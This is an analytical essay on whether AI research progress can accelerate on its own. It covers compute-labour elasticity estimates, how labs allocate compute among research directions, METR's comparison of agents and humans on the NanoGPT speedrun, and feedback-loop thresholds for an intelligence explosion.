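Here a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to use it. Suppose that A is 100 and T is 10, so that C is 100. Doubling A leaves C at 100, but doubling T instead raises C to 400. An analyst who used the conventional formula would divide C by T and see efficiency rise from 10 to 20, although no one had discovered a better algorithm.

Companies have expanded research compute and training runs in the same years, so an analyst who compares research compute with measured efficiency can credit experiments with gains that came from larger runs. Ho makes a similar point about research effort in general and thinks existing studies may greatly overstate its importance.

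But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have the compute for them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. In that case, the record of the past decade would understate what researchers could discover without more training compute.

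### Two formulas for research effort

Economists model the pace of discovery by combining research labour, L, and experimental compute, E, into a single quantity, research effort, R. In the simplest version of the model, doubling R doubles the pace at any given moment.

The Cobb-Douglas formula is

R = E^γ × L^(1−γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of research effort to compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses this form for compute and scientists, and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses it for capital and labour in AI research. If γ is 0.43, cutting compute to a fifth halves the pace, because 5^0.43 is 2. If γ is 0.5, the same cut slows the pace by a factor of 2.2.

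In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) assumed the value of 0.5 to give labour and compute equal weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated γ at about 0.67 from compute's share of research spending, which they guessed was between 0.59 and 0.75.

A company's spending shares can be used to estimate elasticities if it divides its budget well. Suppose that it spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers. One percent more compute costs $20 million and raises research effort by γ percent. One percent more staff costs $10 million and raises it by 1 − γ percent. The company would shift money between the two until an extra dollar raised research effort equally in both, which happens when γ / 20 equals (1 − γ) / 10. This gives a γ of two thirds, the same as compute's share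 of the budget. Research compute took roughly two thirds of OpenAI's research budget in 2024, which gives a similar figure.

The method reveals what managers believe, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and managers can be wrong. They may also buy chips for other reasons, such as serving customers later, which would make the estimate of γ too high.

Ho and Whitfill also compared growth rates at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With γ at 0.67, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and compute contributed three quarters of that growth. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year, almost as fast as research effort.

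By these figures, a single purchase of chips also has a limited effect. Doubling experimental compute would raise the pace by 59 percent at first, but ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so the pace would gradually return towards its old rate. By then, efficiency would be about 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been, which is about five months of progress at 3-fold a year. For that gain to keep growing, a company has to keep adding compute faster than before.

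Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. The constant-elasticity formula allows for shortages that nothing can make up for:

R = (γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits research effort. For example, if γ is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and both inputs start at 1, then as labour grows without limit, its term shrinks towards 0 and R approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. With these values, unlimited researchers using today's compute would speed up progress at most about 30-fold.

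The formula treats both inputs alike, as a comment under Davidson's essay points out, so unlimited compute with today's researchers has the same ceiling. The economic loop mainly adds compute, so this limit is more relevant here. The table shows the pace of discovery relative to today's, with the same staff and γ = 0.5.

| Experimental compute | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
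| A fifth of today's | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times today's | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 2 |

For changes of the size a company might make in a year or two, Cobb-Douglas and a ρ of −0.2 give nearly the same answer, so they are hard to tell apart with real data. Their long-run predictions are very different.

### Is there a low ceiling?

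Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. One study of American manufacturing implies a value of about −0.4, which would cap the speed-up at about sixfold.

Davidson doubts that AI research has so low a ceiling. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one. If they are right, better researchers alone would reach the sixfold ceiling, without the company adding any more. He also points out that the economic studies usually cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and that they count workers without considering whether workers become smarter. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to make better use of whatever they have in abundance, and estimates of ρ tend to move closer to 0. His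 best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, though he could imagine changing it.

The history of AI is another reason to doubt a low ceiling. According to the comment under his essay, the compute available for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of frontier researchers by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would by now be the bottleneck and extra chips would be nearly useless. Companies would also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but they keep buying more.

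This argument assumes that only the amount of compute matters to researchers, not the size of their experiments. If experiments have to be close in size to the frontier model, companies may be buying more compute just to run the same number of them. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, and algorithmic progress has not slowed. But larger training runs may have kept measured progress high while discovery slowed, which weakens his reply.

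### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this question with 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They looked at how the companies reacted when compute became cheaper relative to researchers. If a company is minimising its costs, the constant-elasticity formula implies that

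ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + a constant

where w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, equal to 1 / (1 − ρ). Suppose that the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. At a σ of 1, the company doubles its compute per employee and spends the same share of its budget on it as before. Above 1, it buys so much more that compute's share rises, and the inputs count as substitutes. Below 1, compute's share falls, and they count as complements.

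Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and companies had increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. On this estimate, a company with plenty of money and few researchers could speed up discovery by buying more compute.

They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

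N = x × E / T

T is the compute used to train the company's models, and x accounts for extrapolation from small experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of the frontier run, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In the theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that neither input can replace the other at all. If σ is 0, a company that tripled both its experimental compute and its training compute would not make discoveries any faster.

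The same facts can support both answers. Suppose an operation becomes ten times cheaper while frontier models grow a hundredfold, so each near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. If companies then spend a larger share of their budgets on compute, they may be buying more operations because the price fell, which suggests substitutes, or paying more for experiments they can't do without, which suggests complements.

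Whitfill and Wu ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. The near-frontier estimate stayed around 0 or below in nearly every check.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Later estimates for that same year put final training runs at only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true fraction had stayed constant, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their method in effect assumes an unchanging number of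 frontier experiments, which could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

The shortcut causes a further problem in the near-frontier version, which includes training compute as an explanatory variable. Research compute, which the equation is meant to explain, is calculated as training compute divided by three. The two cancel out, so that estimate of σ measures how headcount moved with prices, given the size of the training runs, and contains no independent information on how companies adjusted their experiments.

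They also list the small number of companies, the chance that some other change drove both prices and hiring, and unreliable wage data, which came partly from job advertisements. Their headcounts included staff who do no research. They don't say which version is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings "inconclusive" in September 2026. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still said only that experimental compute "could be a strong complement to research labor".

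### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

Differences between companies offer indirect evidence. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In a Cobb-Douglas model with γ = 0.5, a lab with a tenth of the compute and the same staff would discover methods at about a third of the pace, or about a fifth with γ = 0.67.

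The record of major inventions is consistent with compute having a strong effect on discovery. OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But they also had the money to hire the best people, so the inventions may owe as much to talent as to chips. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies with less compute have made inventions too. DeepSeek invented a widely noticed form of attention that uses less memory, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips may push companies to try risky designs that save compute, while companies with huge training runs lose much more if such a design fails.

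The gap between American and Chinese models on the ECI has not changed much, even though we would expect poorer companies to fall steadily further behind if each had to find its own methods. The likely reason is that followers copy the leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's reasoning model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of ten times that for o1.

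Epoch AI thinks training a model on a stronger model's answers might cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold. The savings are much larger on particular tests, which makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The method works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train versions with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 62 percent and 34 percent on a test of hard science questions, compared with 72 percent for R1.

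Epoch AI concludes that greater efficiency probably doesn't make up for having a tenth of the compute. That conclusion is about who can compete at the frontier, and it is little help in estimating γ. The ECI gap depends on what followers discover, what they copy, and the size of their training runs, so it could stay steady whether discovery responds weakly or strongly to research compute.

### Varying the compute on purpose

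Ho and Whitfill argue that better statistics on the existing data won't get much further, and that someone should run experiments. A company or funder could give randomly chosen researchers larger compute budgets and compare how much they and other researchers improve the state of the art. Random selection would keep better researchers from systematically receiving more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both staff and compute, so that some teams get more staff, some get more compute and some get more of both. This would be expensive. A cheaper version would give teams extra AI agents instead of extra people, which would also measure the effect of the kind of labour that laboratories are now adding fastest. The cheapest option is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

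The answers could distinguish between the two formulas. Suppose that doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Under Cobb-Douglas with a γ of 0.5, doubling either input alone raises the pace 1.41-fold, and the two gains multiply to exactly 2. If ρ is −1, each gain is only 1.33-fold and their product is 1.78. The further the product falls short of the joint gain, the more the inputs depend on each other. Managers' guesses may be biased, though, and few have seen their compute double while their team stayed the same.

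Even a well-run trial would leave gaps. Showing that a method works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. A short trial could also understate how useful compute would be to a laboratory that had planned around it for years, because a team that receives ten times its usual compute for three months may spend much of that time learning how to use it.

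## Does the money find new kinds of algorithm, or refine the present ones?

So far the money has mostly gone to refining present methods. The Transformer and the training method behind reasoning models both started as small projects, before chatbots earned anything. Money mattered more later, when companies scaled them up. People who worked at OpenAI say it has since concentrated its research on language models, though the company disputes this.

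### Two views of what money does to research

On the optimistic view, a rich laboratory can afford to test ideas that will probably fail, and can immediately scale up the few that succeed on chips it already has. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says that long-term research takes most of the company's compute and investment, and that hundreds of its projects extend beyond any single product.

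LeCun thinks that success with language models keeps companies working on them. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he describes Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging", because each company fears falling behind if it leaves. He left Meta in late 2025 as it turned towards more powerful language models. His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which predict the effects of an action and learn from video, sound and sensor data as well as text.

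Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that managers prefer scaling because it is less risky. A company that adds compute and data to a proven recipe knows it will get a better model, whereas research into something new may produce nothing. As a result, every company is soon doing the same thing.

The main disagreement is over whether a company that earns its money from one method will look seriously for another. Hardly anyone disputes that money helps to scale an idea. Both sides also have a commercial interest in their position. Chen was answering reports that senior staff were leaving, while LeCun and Sutskever raise money on the promise of a different approach.

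### The Transformer

A Google team led by Ashish Vaswani and Noam Shazeer introduced the Transformer in a 2017 paper. Sutskever says that none of the paper's experiments used more than 64 GPUs, which he thinks would equal about two of today's. Google, which earned most of its money from advertising, paid for the work. Its wealth gave the researchers room to try something unusual, but the money didn't come from the kind of product the Transformer later made possible.

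Google put BERT, a Transformer model, into its search engine in October 2019, a little over two years after the Transformer paper. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first hit chatbot to use the design, in 2022. Google had published its work, so OpenAI could earn money from a discovery it hadn't paid for.

Patel pointed out that researchers widely adopted the Transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a laboratory with 50 ideas could tell which one was the next Transformer without a frontier company's compute. Sutskever replied that a laboratory doing something different doesn't need the largest possible scale to prove it. He may be right about convincing his own staff, but convincing everyone else took much more compute in the Transformer's case.

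### Reasoning models

Reasoning models spend more time computing before they answer, and they learn to do so through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The idea has several roots. In 2022 Stanford researchers developed the Self-Taught Reasoner, in which a model generates its own training data, and Digital Trends relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's method resembled it. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, a small OpenAI team called MathGen was already working on school mathematics competitions when the company launched ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's sales can't have paid for the team's start.

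OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, about two years later. It hasn't published how much compute the early experiments took. Sutskever, who helped lead the project, says o1 was "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world". He has an interest in saying so, because his start-up has fewer chips than OpenAI, but the Stanford work also suggests that a university could afford the first steps.

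Investors paid for most of the later work because OpenAI's sales didn't yet cover its research. ChatGPT's success probably helped to attract them, in which case the economic loop contributed at the scaling stage. Researchers still had to compete for the money, and All Global News reports that they had to show progress before OpenAI's leaders would give them staff and GPUs.

Progress was fast once o1 worked, and OpenAI released the much stronger o3 about seven months after o1. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, explains in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a new technique often comes with an overhang of compute, data and efficiency gains that are already available but that nobody has yet applied to it.

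Reasoning models took about two years to reach a product, roughly as long as the Transformer took to reach Google's search engine, so these cases don't show that richer laboratories scale up good ideas faster. Reasoning models also had an easier route, because they started from language models that companies had already trained, and OpenAI only had to add a stage of training. A world model could use the same chips, but its developers would have to collect different data and train it from scratch.

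It's also debatable whether reasoning models are a new kind of algorithm. Jerry Tworek, who built OpenAI's reasoning team, calls them a new paradigm. LeCun could reply that they are still language models. The answer determines whether a language-model company has already found a new paradigm during the boom or the boom has produced only refinements.

### Who gets the chips

Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 to do research that he said was hard to do there. He wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps absorbing new information without forgetting what it knows. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* relays a report that the company repeatedly refused his requests for more compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing language-model design was more promising.

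Pachocki may have been right, since most unusual ideas fail. But Tworek had just led the company's most successful new line of research, so he was in as good a position as anyone to get compute for an unproven idea.

Ten current and former employees also told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. They said researchers on other subjects were often refused compute, or got too little to show whether their ideas worked. The pressure grew in December 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks.

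Chen rejects this description, but his statement and theirs could both be true. If "foundational research" includes better ways to train language models, it could receive most of the compute while other approaches received very little. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how it divides its experimental compute.

OpenAI's recent cuts are only weak evidence that its money goes to refining present kinds of algorithm. By April 2026 it had abandoned video generation, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology that its core language models were the right design to bet on. In July the Chinese outlet 智东西 listed AI hardware and AI for science among the other projects it had cut back or closed. Most of these were products or applications, and closing them frees chips, some of which could in principle go to unusual research.

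Researchers who can't get chips can leave and raise money themselves. Brown University (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised over $1 billion, and SSI has raised $3 billion. Their combined total is about a fifth of OpenAI's research budget for 2025 alone and has to last for years. Sutskever argues that the gap is smaller than it looks, because large companies also have to run products and spread their research over many projects.

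If the next idea needs as little computing at first as the Transformer did, a billion dollars is plenty for the first tests. The boom may then be paying for new kinds of algorithm by making investors willing to fund researchers who leave the large labs.

### Does success use up new ideas?

Research may also narrow because researchers everywhere follow whatever has just worked. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern using 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, 73,089 peer reviews and the publication records of 3.7 million authors.

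To measure attention, they picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for every year. A value of 0 would mean that all keywords were equally common, and a value near 1 that a few dominated. The figure had been flat since 1990, but it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the Transformer appeared. Other measures moved in the same direction:

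- AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025.
- Authors changed their main field 918,862 times over the whole period, and 54 percent of those moves were into AI.
- Reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025.

Lu and colleagues then treated each noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. An idea became active once it appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years, and stopped being active after three years below that threshold. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and again after the Transformer, falling after each jump. The number of active ideas followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number later dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The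 number has begun to bend down again since ChatGPT, though Lu and colleagues call this finding provisional.

The curves are the weakest part of the study. Each has six adjustable numbers, and there are only about six yearly counts for the AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, so a curve could fit almost any pattern. The latest decline may be partly an artefact of missing data. A noun counts for a given year only if it also appears in ten papers the next year, so if the study's December 2025 copy of the database lacked some recent papers, recent ideas would look scarcer than they are. Counting nouns also misses new uses of old words, such as "attention", though Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases.

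The study can't show that money caused the narrowing, because it doesn't measure funding or compute. The timing suggests that language-model revenue didn't start it, since attention began to narrow in 2017 and ChatGPT came out in 2022. Lu and colleagues also found the same cycle in structural biology, after a new molecular imaging method and after AlphaFold. A striking success may be enough to attract researchers, and revenue may only strengthen that effect.

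They argue that a breakthrough recombines ideas that the current paradigm hasn't absorbed, so a narrower field should take longer to find the next one. They did not test whether it does. The papers also leave out whatever companies keep secret. Reasoning models came out in 2024, even though researchers' attention was by then much narrower than before the Transformer.

### Progress that doesn't sell, and progress that stalls

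Better algorithms don't always bring in more money. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help a model find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value. Algorithmic efficiency may raise the two at very different rates. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency makes a model 20 percent better at work that customers pay for, the second adds 10 percent, and the third adds 5. The elasticity of broad capability to efficiency is then falling, and they call its rate of change a superelasticity. A shortage of data about ordinary work could cause this decline, even while the same models kept improving at optimising algorithms.

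They admit that the division is oversimplified. Models may improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, which include much of programming, and customers buy a lot of that. Skills could also spread from easily checked tasks to others. But if the division held, revenue growth would slow just when companies most needed a new method to reach the rest of the economy.

Progress can also stall inside the training process. Suppose that a reinforcement learning run spends half of its compute producing attempts at problems and half learning from them, and that AI agents can improve only the code that produces attempts. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of two necessary processes, the costs add up:

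1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the learning half, and A₂ that of the half that agents can improve. Doubling A₂ cuts total compute by 25 percent. Doubling A₂ again cuts another 12.5 percent of the original total, and a tenfold improvement still leaves 55 percent. No improvement in A₂ can cut the total by more than half. Measured efficiency would rise quickly and then level off, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

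They expect agents to help most where results take little computing to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new model designs, which take a lot of computing to test. Revenue from better models could pay for those tests, but only if managers are willing to use the chips for unfamiliar designs.

### What agents found in NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some evidence of how quickly easy improvements run out. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In July 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, compared what people and agents achieved on the speedrun for the same money.

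METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. That cost stayed about the same as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, so contributors weren't obviously running out of ideas.

METR then had six models try to beat the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each run had 32 chips and a budget of up to $10,000 for the agent and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up on retesting. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have improved it by about 4 percent.

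METR summarizes each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but it depends heavily on the cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1 percent improvement, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

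The older models' gains stopped early. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 helped about as much as going from $500 to $1,000. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes the fruit within reach and a larger budget doesn't help it reach higher.

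The agents mostly refined existing methods. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different settings of the same few options. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Human contributors more often changed the model's design or the software around it. The Muon optimizer, which developers have since widely adopted, was invented for NanoGPT.

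The agents don't seem to have lacked compute. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, while the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Ideas may not be the bottleneck for frontier models, where a test can cost millions of dollars. METR also tested agents working alone on one small problem that other agents had already helped to optimise, and it thinks its set-up wasted compute.

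Newer models do better in a related contest that counts training steps and focuses on the optimizer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent of that gap and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent, but no model beat the human record. The percentages can't be compared with METR's, but they suggest that better models get further before their gains run out.

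## Can the loop make progress accelerate on its own?

Progress might accelerate on its own, but probably not yet. Rough estimates suggest that the core loop, in which models help to build their successors, is too weak to keep accelerating by itself. The economic loop is probably too weak as well. But the strengths of the two loops add up, and under generous assumptions their total is enough to sustain acceleration.

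Diminishing returns like those in the NanoGPT contest don't rule out acceleration. They determine how strong the loops have to be to overcome them.

### The threshold

Cunningham and colleagues start from Jones's equation, hold research labour fixed and ask whether algorithmic efficiency grows faster as it rises. It does only if doubling efficiency more than doubles the yearly improvement, which means that the elasticity of new improvement to existing efficiency exceeds 1. Below 1, the growth rate falls over time, and studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have estimated elasticities well below 1.

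The next version of the model adds the core loop. Suppose 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 1 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.5 percent. The strength of this loop is the product of the two, 0.5. If existing efficiency also has a direct effect of 0.2 on the yearly improvement, the total is 0.7 and growth fades. With better AI models, the effect of capability on the yearly improvement might be 0.9 instead of 0.5. The total would then be 1.1, and growth would speed up without any new staff or chips.

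Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require AI to do all the research, and even full automation doesn't guarantee it, because ideas may get harder to find faster than models get better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that would reach infinity in finite time.

### Three loops through capability

The version above treats compute as an outside input. Once revenue pays for compute, compute belongs inside the loop, and a company can accelerate by buying more of it with what its models earn. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add economic output, which can stand for a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Better models can then lead to better models in three ways:

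1. Better models speed up research, and the algorithms that result improve the next model. This is the core loop.
2. Better models bring in money for larger training runs and more data, which improve the next model without any new algorithm.
3. Better models bring in money for experiments and for running AI agents, and the algorithms that result improve the next model.

All three loops start and end at capability, so their strengths add. Progress accelerates if a small rise in capability eventually comes back, through the three loops together, as a larger one. In simplified notation, the condition is

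r × h × q + v × (q + d) + r × s × v × q > 1

with one term for each loop, in the same order. The letters stand for:

- q, the ECI points that a model gains when its training compute, or its algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor of e (about 2.7)
- d, the points it gains when its data grow by the same factor
- h, the growth in research effort from one more ECI point
- v, the growth in revenue from one more ECI point
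- r, the research return, which is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises after a lasting 1 percent rise in research effort
- s, compute's share of research spending

Both h and v are natural logarithms. If revenue triples over 15 points, for instance, v is ln 3 / 15, or about 0.073.

The formula assumes that compute and data grow in proportion to revenue. It also assumes that the second loop's strength is below 1, since a stronger loop would produce acceleration on its own.

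The sum is a special case of a result by Davidson and colleagues, which covers any network of research sectors that make one another more productive. The result uses a table of how strongly each input, such as training compute or algorithmic efficiency, speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the inputs amplify one another overall, exceeds 1.

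Davidson and colleagues find that automating research can offset diminishing returns by strengthening both the technological and the economic loop. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, together with 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, the date at which the model's growth becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The six-year result depends on fully automated software research, which no company has achieved.

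Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of the literature that automating production could be enough by itself to accelerate growth across the whole economy. If machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

### The core loop needs 15 percent and may have 9

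Cunningham and colleagues applied only the core loop to real data. They set r at 1 and q at 6.5, so the loop accelerates by itself if h exceeds 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

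One estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Early studies did not clearly show that AI helped programmers, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came over the 16 points, it amounts to 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required around a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

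The fourfold figure is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. Spread over the 16 points, a twofold gain would be 4 percent a point. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey in Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points are not for the same model.

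Making engineers more productive speeds up research as a whole by less, because research also needs compute for experiments. If labour makes up a third of research spending, and the usual Cobb-Douglas formula holds, making the staff four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3 percent a point, a fifth of the threshold.

The research return of 1 could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues calculated it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and assumed that both triple each year. The efficiency figure dates from 2024. The growth in research effort comes from companies' total staff, not just researchers, and from chips worldwide, not just those used for experiments. It also leaves out AI agents, even though OpenAI said in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold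 in six months. A higher return lowers the threshold:

| Research return | Where it comes from | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15 percent |
| 1.2 | low central estimate for three AI subfields | 13 percent |
| 1.9 | high central estimate for three AI subfields | 8 percent |
| 2.1 | efficiency growing 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 7 percent |

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return. If the true return is at the top of that range, a 9 percent gain is already enough.

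The last row fits poorly with the rest of the calibration. If each e-fold improvement adds 6.5 ECI points, tenfold annual growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year by itself. Training compute for notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year over the long run, and that growth would add another 9 or 10 points a year. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points in total. Efficiency that triples each year would add only about 7 points a year, which fits that pace better.

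The value of q also has problems. It is the slope of a line that relates models' ECI scores to their training compute. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, with better algorithms and data, so the slope may include some of the effect of those improvements. Using the same number for algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better algorithm helps as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, which may not be true of scale-dependent algorithms.

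Company budgets give a second, much lower estimate of h. Under certain assumptions about how a company divides its money, h equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 that compares the value of a more capable agent with the value of more agents. On this estimate, agents would have to account for at least half of all research spending before the core loop could pass the threshold. At OpenAI the share was probably closer to 1 percent in the autumn of 2026, though it was growing very quickly. But OpenAI's survey of its researchers suggests that a budget share may understate what agents are worth.

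A single capability score may also be too crude for this purpose. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the benchmark model, in which a more efficient AI is equivalent to more researchers. That model implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The alternative is to separate capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (research output per unit of compute on those tasks). Laboratories could then estimate the strength of each part from growth rates they can observe.

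Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this claim, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In August 2025, METR surveyed forecasters, who thought a sharp acceleration was unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave an 8 percent chance. The survey came before most of the recent improvement in coding agents.

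### What revenue could add

Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the two economic loops. The calculation below adds illustrative estimates that are not theirs. It keeps q at 6.5 and r at 1, assumes compute makes up two thirds of research spending, and ignores data.

Suppose first that revenue triples for every 15 ECI points. If models gain about 15 points a year, that would match the roughly threefold yearly revenue growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI companies. A company that doubles its training compute gains 4.5 points, which raises its revenue by 39 percent. If it spends the extra revenue in the same proportions as before, its training compute rises by another 39 percent. Each further round adds less, because the strength of the loop is 6.5 × 0.073, or 0.48, which is below 1.

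The discovery loop works the same way, with an extra step. If researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by 10 percent, the model gains 0.6 points and revenue rises by 4.6 percent, so the company buys 4.6 percent more research compute. Since compute is only two thirds of research, research effort rises by 3.1 percent, and efficiency eventually rises by the same amount. A 10 percent improvement therefore leads to a further 3.1 percent, so the loop's strength is about 0.32.

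If revenue instead grows tenfold for every 15 points, as in the AI Futures Project's rule, both loops are about twice as strong.

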